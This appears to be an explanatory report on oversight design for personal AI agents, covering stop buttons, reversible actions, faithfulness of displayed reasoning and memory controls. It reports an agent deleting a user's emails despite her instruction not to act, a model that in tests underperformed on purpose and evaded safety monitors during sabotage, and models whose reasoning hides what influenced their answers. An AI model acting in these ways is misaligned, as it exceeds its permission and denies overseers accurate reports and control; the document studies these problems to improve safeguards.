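Participants in the summary study particularly valued seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find, which a list of actions would leave out. Picking these out of a long log automatically is still a research problem. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitoring software can find consequential choices that an agent never mentioned to its user and point to the evidence.

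The full log should still be available, because Dana may need it to dispute a charge. It also needs its own protection. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of blind people using agents on their own computers, treated the logs as sensitive because they could contain screenshots, commands and past interactions. Any evidence shown in screenshots should also be given as text, so that a blind owner can use it.

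### Stopping

The safety researcher whose case Yan describes is Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw to her main email inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had followed her instructions for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it began deleting messages.

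Yue wrote in a post on February 23 that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and "had to RUN" to the Mac mini, a small desktop computer. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that her screenshots showed her ordering it to stop by instant message. Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports hundreds deleted or archived under a headline about an "entire inbox". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again.

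According to LatestLY, the failure happened during "compaction" of the large inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the program running the model replaces older parts with a summary. If the summary left out Yue's instruction, the model no longer had it. The test inbox may never have been large enough to trigger compaction, in which case weeks of good behaviour there were little evidence of how the assistant would handle the real one.

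An instruction doesn't guarantee what the model will do, even if it stays in the text the model reads. The agent's later promise was no more binding than Yue's original request. Since she wanted suggestions, the agent needed permission to read her mail but not to delete it. A program that refused every deletion would have protected her whether or not her request was still in the text.

A stop message in the chat has the same weakness. It may also arrive late, because the program often passes new messages to the model only after the current tool call has finished. A stop button should instead act on the program, which then runs no further calls. Similarly, Magentic-UI hands over control immediately when a user clicks in the agent's browser.

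The button also has to stop work already running outside the main loop. If the model has made one call that deletes 200 messages, blocking the next call won't help, so the mail tool has to check for a stop between messages. The same command should apply to any other agents the assistant has started and to tasks scheduled for later. The button has to work from the owner's phone even if the assistant runs on a computer at home. As a last resort, she can disconnect the assistant in her mail provider's settings, which works even if the assistant's software doesn't respond.

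Stopping does not reverse anything. Suppose Dana had pressed the button at 10:33, two minutes after the assistant booked her flight. She should see something like this:

> Stopped at 10:33.
> Done: flight booked, $410. You can cancel for free until 10:31 tomorrow.
> Unknown: hotel request sent at 10:33, no reply yet.
> Cancelled: email to Maria Ortiz on landing.

The hotel request is harder to handle because it may already have gone through. If the assistant doesn't keep track of it, Dana may have a room she doesn't know about, or two rooms if she restarts the task and the assistant tries again. The assistant should therefore check whether the first request went through before it sends another.

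### Undoing

Some actions can be reversed completely. If the assistant adds the trip to Dana's private calendar, she can delete the entry and nothing remains. Other actions are *compensable*, meaning a second action can make up for the first, though it may cost money or leave a trace. For example, she can cancel a hotel booking, perhaps for a fee. *Irreversible* actions, such as sending 14 phone numbers to a venue, can't be taken back.

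| Dana's action | Class | What she can do afterwards | What to ask beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the trip to her private calendar | Reversible | Delete the entry | Nothing |
| Draft an email to the client | Reversible | Discard the draft | Nothing |
| Move old travel mail to the trash | Reversible until the trash is emptied | Restore it | Nothing for a few messages, approval for hundreds |
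| Book the flight | Compensable, free for 24 hours | Cancel, later for a fee | Approval of the plan, and again if the flight changes |
| Reserve the hotel | Compensable, free until the 12th | Cancel | The same |
| Decline the supplier's dinner | Compensable in part | Apologise and ask to come after all | Approval |
| Pay the $38 parking bill | Compensable if the company agrees | Request a refund | Nothing below her $50 limit |
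| Email the client on landing | Irreversible | Send a correction | Approval of the wording in advance |
| Send the attendee list to the venue | Irreversible | Ask the venue to delete it | Blocked by her "never" rule |
| Delete files permanently | Irreversible | Nothing, unless a backup exists | Blocked by her "never" rule |

An action's class can change over time. The flight moves down the table after 24 hours, so the record should show the deadline and the assistant should remind Dana before it passes. The number of items also matters, because restoring five messages takes a minute, while finding the important ones among thousands in the trash could take an afternoon.

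Software has trouble judging whether an action can be undone. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. The effect of a click depends on the button, so a language model judges each click. This carries the same risk of error as other automated review.

An assistant can often choose a more reversible way to do the same thing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs that change nothing, and deletion to a recycle bin. A draft is the simplest, because Dana can correct it before anyone else reads it.

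Delayed sending holds an email for a set time so that the owner can cancel it. Ten seconds may be enough for someone who has just pressed "Send" herself, but it is useless if the assistant sends the email while she is in a meeting. An hour's hold with a notification would give Dana a real chance to cancel. Because her silence would count as consent, the hold suits only messages that she has already allowed the assistant to send. An hour's delay would defeat the purpose of her landing email, so it is better for her to approve the wording when she approves the plan.

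*Snapshots* are saved copies of files or settings from a particular moment. If the assistant ruins a folder, Dana can restore the version from before the task. But restoring the whole folder would also remove her own later changes, so she needs to be able to select individual files. The snapshots must be stored where the assistant can't delete them. They also cover only her own data, so restoring yesterday's mailbox won't remove an email from the client's inbox.

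An assistant can ask for approval less often when its actions are easy to undo. Half of the 12 participants in the Magentic-UI study thought approval was unnecessary for adding items to a shopping cart, but participants supported it for payments, emails and subscriptions. The threshold for acting without asking is higher when an action is hard to reverse, so the assistant should focus its approval prompts on those actions.

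The order of the steps matters too. If the assistant buys a non-refundable flight first and then finds that every affordable hotel is full, Dana must either lose $410 or exceed her limit. If it first finds a room with free cancellation, it can ask her to approve the flight and hotel in one prompt, while she can still refuse the whole trip.

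## What displayed reasoning tells the owner

Dana's activity record can show that her assistant booked a meeting for Thursday, but it may not show why the assistant didn't choose Wednesday. Many products display text labelled "thinking" or "reasoning" to explain such choices. These labels are used for four kinds of display, which differ in how well they would help her find a mistake.

### Four displays of one choice

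Maria Ortiz, Dana's client contact, offers to go through the workshop budget on Wednesday at 10 or Thursday at 2. The assistant accepts Thursday. Dana would have chosen Wednesday, because she has to submit the budget by Thursday noon. Her calendar still shows a site visit on Wednesday morning, although the venue has cancelled it by email.

A *reasoning trace* is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. The raw trace for this choice might run to several hundred words, including these:

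> Wednesday at 10 overlaps with the site visit, but the visit is tentative, so I could ask if it can move. Thursday at 2 is free and gives more time for the figures. I checked the time zone, and both are Mountain. I'll choose Thursday.

The product might instead show a summary of the trace:

> I compared both times with your calendar and chose the one that fits better.

If Dana asks "Why Thursday?", the model writes an explanation after the fact:

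> Thursday gives you an extra day to prepare and keeps Wednesday morning free for focused work.

Finally, the interface could show the evidence used, including sources, rules applied and options rejected:

For example, an assistant could show its owner that Maria Ortiz offered Wednesday at 10:00 or Thursday at 14:00, with a link to the email. It could then say that it rejected Wednesday because the time overlaps "Site visit, tentative" in the owner's calendar, and it follows a rule against booking over existing entries. It could also say that it hasn't checked recent mail about the site visit.

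If Dana sees the evidence, she can find the mistake in seconds, because she knows the site visit was cancelled. The raw trace contains the same fact, but she would have to search for it. It also gives a second reason, so she couldn't tell which one the assistant acted on. The summary is accurate but gives her nothing to check. The explanation does the most harm, because it sounds sensible and leaves out the site visit. If Dana replies that she doesn't need extra time to prepare, the assistant will still treat the next cancelled appointment as real.

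The program around the model can fill in much of the evidence display from its own records, such as the email it opened and the calendar entry the search returned. These records show what information the model had, but not which fact decided its choice. If ordinary code enforces the rule against double booking, the "rejected" line reports what that code did. If the model weighed the two times itself, the line is the model's own claim and may be wrong. The program could test that claim by hiding the site visit and having the model choose again several times, without committing Dana to anything. If the model now usually picks Wednesday, the site visit affected the original choice.

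### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which displayed reasoning describes what actually produced the answer or action. A model's internal workings are hard to interpret directly, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains, so researchers usually look for behaviour that doesn't fit the displayed text.

In one widely used test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose hints change 40 out of 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. The model scores 25%, because the 60 unchanged answers are excluded.

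Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint's influence 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint's influence tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not evidence of honesty. When further training led models to exploit the hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

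Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, most of them newer. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Admission rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training and family predicted the rate better than its size did.

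When a hint suggested which answer the user favoured, the models acknowledged its influence 53.9% of the time. A personal assistant reads such hints all day in its owner's mail and stored preferences. Young also ran a keyword search, which found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. An owner who sees only the answer would therefore miss most of them.

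These rates are approximate. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from tasks such as arranging a meeting. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and justify it differently each time. An assistant might agree that Thursday suits Dana better than Wednesday, then agree to the opposite in a new session.

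A trace with a low score can still be useful. Young cites researchers who argue that traces can help reveal misbehaviour even when they don't fully match the model's internal process. If the trace mentions the site visit, Dana has something to check, but the visit may have decided the matter even if the trace leaves it out.

### What companies show, and what monitors can see

Most owners never see a raw reasoning trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries, while DeepSeek-R1 makes its raw trace available. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS models write a separate commentary for the user, which may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

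Companies may withhold raw reasoning traces because they are long and hard to follow, and because competitors could use them to train their own models. Withholding them may also help with safety. If customers read every trace, a company would be tempted to train its models to keep the traces presentable, and those models might leave out what a safety monitor needs to see.

OpenAI runs such monitors on all customer work in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools. Astra is also the model behind Dots. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on September 3, reports that Astra's traces are harder to monitor than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately perform badly without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying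 out sabotage. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in the traces, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The results therefore don't show that Dots conceal things from their owners, but the trend is unwelcome for a company that relies on reading traces. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

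A Dot's owner has less information than OpenAI's monitors. She sees at most a summary of the reasoning trace, which can't include anything the trace left out.

### Whether visible reasoning improves judgement

Even if the assistant showed Dana a faithful trace of its reasoning, she might not judge its choices any better. The display improves her judgment only if it widens the gap between how often she accepts right choices and how often she accepts wrong ones. If it makes her accept more of both, it is mainly persuading her.

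Early experiments found that explanations often persuaded people to accept a model's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide whether reviews were positive, with help from a model that was right 84% of the time. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% when they saw the model's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the average barely changed.

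Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong.

| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
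| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so people with no further help agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, but more with right ones. People therefore made slightly fewer mistakes overall, but they also accepted more of the wrong answers that a check should catch. Only links to sources both increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

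These explanations argued for an answer and did not claim to show how the model had reached it. Palod and colleagues compared such explanations with actual reasoning traces. They gave 125 people with a high-school education problems that few of them could solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

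| What accompanied the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the raw trace raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. By that measure, it improved people's judgement about as much as the arguments for and against did. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Each group also had only 25 people, so a difference of seven percentage points is about seven judgements, and the paper reports no significance tests for its main results.

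In 83% of cases, participants said the argument for the answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it, compared with 56.5% for the raw trace. But a different model had written that argument after seeing the answer, so the argument could not have described DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. An owner's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy.

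Dana also knows things that her assistant doesn't, such as when the budget is due. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment on this situation, in which 752 people acted as hiring managers. In the second half of the task, participants could see each candidate's personality rating, which strongly affected the right decision, and they knew that the AI could not. They made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds.

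People's final decisions matched the AI's in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw long reasoning. The extra information improved their accuracy by 18.2 points with no reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning, and 15.0 with long reasoning. Part of this difference may come from the first half, when people and the AI had the same information but the AI used it better, so displayed reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate by leading them to follow the AI more often. The effect is modest, but it occurred even though people knew exactly what the AI was missing. Dana might similarly read a fluent argument for Thursday and give too little weight to her own deadline.

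### When an error is cheap to verify

Explanations can help people catch errors if they make checking much easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which people saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion, which was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

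The highlighted path reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions in large mazes, which take much longer to solve, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. A written version of the path ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because people had to trace it through the maze themselves. In a follow-up with just 15 people, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more, so they seem to check more when the result matters to them and checking takes little effort.

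A raw trace resembles the written path. All the steps may be there, but Dana has to compare them with her calendar and mail to find the bad one. The software can do part of that comparison and show her the conflict:

> Calendar: site visit, Wednesday 9:00 to 12:00.
> Email from Larimer Hall, Monday: the visit is cancelled.

Kim and colleagues' study suggests that people are less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicts itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Because there were so few contradictory explanations and the researchers did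 not plant the contradictions, other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

Omissions in an AI's reasoning are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people whether an AI's reasoning about a moral situation contained an error. People reported one in 69% of the cases with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations, so some of their correct reports were probably guesses. Omissions were also the most common error in the models' unaltered reasoning.

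In Dana's case, the assistant's decisive omission was failing to look for the email. A line saying "Not checked: recent mail about the site visit" shows the owner that omission. The model may not detect what it left out, so the program should generate the line from a fixed list of checks for each kind of task. For a meeting, the list could include cancellations, travel time and deadlines.

### Citations that nobody opens

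Linking a claim to the email or calendar entry behind it also makes the claim easy to check, but only if the owner opens the link or already knows what the source contains. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, although every participant saw links in four of the eight tasks. The links still reduced agreement with wrong answers on average. Some participants wrote that they had changed their answer because a source contradicted the model, while others said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links.

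CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports that most interviewees in the United States and India treated the sources shown by a chatbot as proof of accuracy, and that few checked them every time. In a survey described in Press Gazette's *Unreliable AI answers are good enough for most users of platforms*, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. People may overstate how often they would click, so the true share could be lower.

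The reassurance people get from citations is often unjustified. Sohn et al. (2025) cite research in which about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations failed to support the answer. Even irrelevant citations raised trust, but people who opened a mismatched source reported much less trust. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources on subjective questions. A link to an airline's fare page would probably reassure Dana about a price, but a link is unlikely to convince her that a hotel is charming.

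Matching claims more closely to evidence may not change what people do. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed each claim in an answer about research papers beside its evidence. They reported less trust in the language model than with an ordinary interface but relied on its answers about as much. Time pressure may have kept some of them from acting on their doubts.

A personal assistant should display the relevant words from the source next to each claim. Dana can then compare "Larimer Hall confirmed the room for 40 people" with the sentence from the venue's email without opening anything. The program should copy that sentence directly from the email, because the model could invent a quotation. The program can also check that any numbers and dates in the claim appear in the quoted text before showing it. These steps wouldn't catch every misreading, but they would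 stop a link to an email about a different room from making the claim look supported.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to make people think before the AI's suggestion can influence them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and picked a lower-carbohydrate substitute for one ingredient. An AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

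When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it at once, and 48% of the time with the three designs that encouraged thought. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. People with no AI still did best on these questions, finding the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% with the three designs and 8% with the immediate suggestion.

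Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people did equally well with the immediate suggestion and the slower designs. The slower designs seemed more complex to use and mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. They therefore make the most sense where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

For a few decisions that depend on Dana's judgement, such as whether to tell a client about a delay, the interface could hide the assistant's recommendation until she has picked an answer. She would gain nothing from having to do this for every meeting time. Once she has answered, the assistant should avoid arguing with her, because displayed reasoning drew Chen and colleagues' participants towards the AI even though they had also decided first. If Dana has chosen Wednesday, the assistant could say "Your calendar shows a site visit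 then", which gives her a fact to check. Three paragraphs in favour of Thursday would pressure her to give in.

The assistant could also ask for information it lacks. Asking "Is there anything about Wednesday or Thursday that isn't in your calendar?" would have revealed the budget deadline. Chen and colleagues suggest studying this kind of exchange but did not test it.

### Showing uncertainty

An assistant can express doubt as a number, in words, or by naming the fact it is unsure about. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a recommendation with a confidence score outperformed both the model and people working alone, but no group saw the recommendation without the score, so the experiment doesn't show how much the score contributed. The researchers also had to correct the model's scores beforehand, because the scores matched its accuracy poorly. Buçinca and colleagues showed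 one group the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and found no significant difference from showing the explanation alone.

Language models have the same problem when they state their own confidence. Palod and colleagues cite one study in which the models were often overconfident, and another in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. Even if the assistant is right in 80% of the choices it marks "80% sure", Dana doesn't know which of them are wrong.

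Confident wording can also discourage checking. Park and colleagues gave some explanations a confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt". People who read these explanations were less likely to report an error, even though they didn't trust the AI more or agree with it more often. Dana might therefore read less carefully when the tone is confident, even if she says it doesn't affect her. An assistant should not write "Thursday is clearly best" when its only evidence is that one calendar entry overlaps.

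Naming the doubtful fact makes the error cheap to verify:

> I accepted Thursday because of the site visit on Wednesday, which your calendar lists as tentative. If the visit is off, Wednesday at 10 may still be available. (Check my mail) (Ask Maria about Wednesday)

The assistant could have settled this doubt by searching Dana's mail before it replied, and it should do so whenever a search is quick. Only Dana can say whether she would rather meet before the deadline. The display should show the doubts that remain and could change the choice. If every message warned that the assistant may be mistaken, Dana would soon stop reading the warning, as people do with approval prompts.

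## How memory is stored, used and corrected

Memory saves an owner from having to repeat herself, but a wrong memory can make the assistant keep making the same mistake. When the assistant accepted a Thursday meeting because of a cancelled site visit, Dana got one badly timed meeting. If it had also stored "keeps Wednesday mornings free", it might have turned down Wednesday meetings for months.

### From a remark to an action

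Suppose Dana types, "I'm vegetarian, so find somewhere near the office for Thursday's team lunch." The model answers the request and may also save part of the message for later. The version of ChatGPT that researchers have studied most closely does this by calling a tool named "bio", which stores a sentence such as "User is vegetarian". In other systems, a separate model reads the conversation afterwards and extracts what seems worth keeping.

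When an assistant saves a memory, it paraphrases what its owner said and can add things the owner didn't say. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for bands like Nirvana, which ChatGPT saved as "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else.

The system then compares the new entry with its existing ones and can add it, replace an older one or merge the two. If Dana once mentioned enjoying a fish restaurant, a merged entry might read "vegetarian, but eats fish". Merging keeps the store short, but it can discard the dates and original wording. Without those, Dana can't see that the fish dinner came before she became a vegetarian.

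When the user starts a new task, the program around the model can give the model every stored entry if there are only a few dozen. If there are thousands, the program searches for the entries closest in meaning to the request, usually by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. An entry on the right topic can still be wrong for the occasion. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions, chatbots that people talk to for company. One user wanted something iced to cool down, and the companion reminded them to avoid cold things.

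Finally, the model acts on the entry, often without mentioning it. If the assistant suggests vegetarian restaurants and Dana picks one, it may treat her choice as further evidence that the entry is right.

### Four kinds of memory and what "delete" removes

Assistants can combine four kinds of memory, and deleting works differently in each.

| Kind of memory | What the system keeps | What the owner can delete | What may remain |
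|---|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | Short, separate statements | One entry | The chat it came from |
| Generated profile | A summary that the system rewrites from many chats | A sentence or topic | The chats behind it, from which the next rewrite may restore it |
| Search over past chats | The chats themselves | A chat | Entries or profile sentences already made from it |
| Connected accounts | Access to mail, files and calendars | The original item, or the connection | Anything the assistant has already copied into a chat or its memory |

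An owner who wants to remove one fact may therefore have to look in several places. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google tells Gemini users they may need to both delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that supplied the information.

Xu and colleagues also watched 15 people try to make an assistant forget something. They gave each person a mock account with 12 saved entries and a prepared message, based on something the person had once regretted sharing. Only three people found the memory settings. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget, and two deleted the chat. One of the seven asked it to forget a phone number, then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant replied that it didn't remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant didn't believe the reply.

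The confirmation should therefore come from the program that deletes the entry, not from the model, and it should list what is left:

> Deleted: the memory entry "Dana is vegetarian".
> Still available to the assistant: your chat about the team lunch. (Delete this too)

### What donated chats reveal

Outsiders can rarely see what a company's memory system has stored. Two groups of researchers therefore asked ChatGPT users to download and donate their data. In a study that appeared in February 2026, Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular users, nearly all from the United States and Europe. Of these, 65 had memory entries, with 2,050 entries in total.

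The researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "note that". They found such a request for 84 entries (4%) and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search also covered Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for typing errors. They found no request behind 95.36% of the updates, almost the same share as in the earlier study.

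The two studies agree, so it is likely that people seldom tell ChatGPT what to remember. The studies don't show that people would have objected to what it stored, since someone who says "I'm vegetarian" may well want the assistant to remember it. Keyword searches can also miss a request such as "from now on, use metric units", or wrongly count a message about a grocery store as an instruction to store something.

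Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries' contents. It labelled 28% as containing personal data, as EU data-protection law defines it, and about 7% as containing the kinds of data that the law protects most strictly. In all, 35% of participants had health information in memory. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. But about 140 of the 2,050 entries fell into the most protected group, and the researchers detected only 84 requests of any kind, so ChatGPT apparently saved dozens of sensitive entries unasked. The exact number is uncertain because GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time.

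Fifty-two percent of the entries described a state of mind. Most of these concerned wishes, a category that includes both ordinary preferences and life goals, but some were more intimate, such as a user's fear of failing in major career decisions.

A model also checked each entry against the user's history and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. If Dana had 100 entries, about nine would have little or no basis. Some unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that the judging model couldn't see. But the history included earlier memory entries, so an entry that repeated an old mistake could count as well supported. The same problem affects the paper's headline claim that 84% of entries are "directly grounded" in what users wrote. The researchers define that figure as the average share of an entry's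 words that appear somewhere in the history.

Zaman and Hoque focused on health disclosures and report them in 41% of the updates. But their risk scores class 82% of the same updates as containing no personal health data, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Nearly two-thirds of the supposed health disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation. They also told the labelling model to assume that any symptom was the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so a parent asking about a child's rash could be counted as the patient.

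Their observation about time is more useful for designers. When users asked about passing symptoms, ChatGPT recorded them as lasting ones, such as that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They did not count how often this happened, and they altered personal details in their examples to protect users. But the error is easy to make, because a present-tense sentence doesn't show when a symptom ends.

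Both studies cover ChatGPT's older system of separate memory entries. OpenAI has since introduced a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that combines information from many chats. By September 2026, ChatGPT showed a Memory Summary by default, and users could see separate entries only by switching back to the older system. As far as Zaman and Hoque know, the data users can download no longer includes memory entries, so other researchers may be unable to repeat these studies.

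### Current controls in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

According to Xu and colleagues, users of these three assistants could switch memory off, remove retained information, or start a chat that wouldn't contribute to memory as of September 2026. This kind of chat is called a temporary chat in ChatGPT and Gemini and an incognito chat in Claude. Users have to choose it before the conversation starts, so it doesn't help someone who mentions an illness halfway through an ordinary conversation about train times.

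ChatGPT and Claude differ in what they save by default. OpenAI says ChatGPT may automatically save anything that seems useful for later, including sensitive information. In August, Anthropic added a setting that keeps topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity out of Claude's memory, with tighter limits on government identity numbers and financial account numbers. The same update let users edit Claude's memory by topic. It also shared that memory between ordinary chats and Claude Cowork, so something a user mentions in a chat can affect what Claude later does with their files.

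Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can draw on email, files, calendar events, photos, contacts and location, and on inferences that combine them. An owner who wonders how Gemini reached a conclusion may have to search much more than her chats. A summary is easier to read than 100 separate entries, but she still needs to know which message or file led to a line such as "manages a chronic condition".

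### A summary, a file or reviewed entries

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people keep better track of an agent's memory when they review it entry by entry. The 132 participants had all used AI programming tools. Each spent about two hours building two rental websites with a programming agent, in two sessions per site.

One group had automatic memory, where the agent saved entries by itself and people could read a summary and ask for changes in the chat. A second group shared an editable text file with the agent. The third used MemoSync, the researchers' own system, which proposed entries for approval. Before each round of work, MemoSync showed which entries it planned to use. It cited entries while it worked and checked afterwards whether it had followed them.

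After each session, participants rated how well each stored entry matched what they wanted the agent to remember. They also rated how accurately they thought the agent had retained it, and the researchers compared this second rating with the system's records.

| | Automatic, with a summary | Editable file | Reviewed entries (MemoSync) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored content matched what the person wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
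| Person correctly judged what the agent had stored | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Score on the programming tasks | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Times the person checked memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Times the person approved or changed something | Under 1 | Under 1 | 25.3 |

The editable file came last on the first two measures, although it gave people the most direct access. Zhang and colleagues think people lost track of its contents as it grew. In interviews they held beforehand, ten of 12 programmers said they usually checked memory only after something had gone wrong. One of the nine programmers who later used MemoSync for a week had kept a memory file of more than 2,000 lines.

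MemoSync differed from the other designs in several ways at once, so the experiment doesn't show which feature helped. The ratings are also somewhat biased in its favour. Someone who has just approved an entry will probably say it is what they wanted, and the questionnaire covered only saved entries, so it missed anything the agent should have saved but didn't.

MemoSync's users checked or changed memory about 96 times, roughly once every minute and a half, and reported no more effort than the other groups. But they were paid to concentrate on the task for two hours. If Dana had to review memory that often while her assistant booked a dentist, she would probably start approving entries unread, as people do with permission prompts. In the week-long trial, four of the nine programmers wanted the system to go ahead without asking when the answer was already clear. One thought it should save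 an explicitly stated preference immediately.

A personal assistant could follow that advice. If Dana says she is vegetarian, it can save the fact and show her a short notice. If it infers something she never said, it should ask her before saving it or use the guess only for the current task.

### Notices, end dates and separate memories

If the assistant shows a notice when it saves a memory, the owner can check the entry while she still remembers what she wrote. Zaman and Hoque propose a line such as "Saved to health context: Hypertension", with buttons to undo or edit it. When they tried ChatGPT themselves, its "memory updated" notice did not appear every time. Chat notices also don't help with entries that a background process creates overnight, so the assistant should list those the next time the owner opens it.

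Some facts need an end date. One entry in Dash and colleagues' data recorded that a person was preparing for a job interview, which stops being true on the day of the interview. The assistant could let that entry expire then and a remark about a sore throat expire after two weeks. An allergy should stay until the owner removes it. Software will sometimes estimate incorrectly how long a fact lasts, so the owner should be able to see and change the end date. MemoSync instead flags entries that look outdated and asks whether to keep them.

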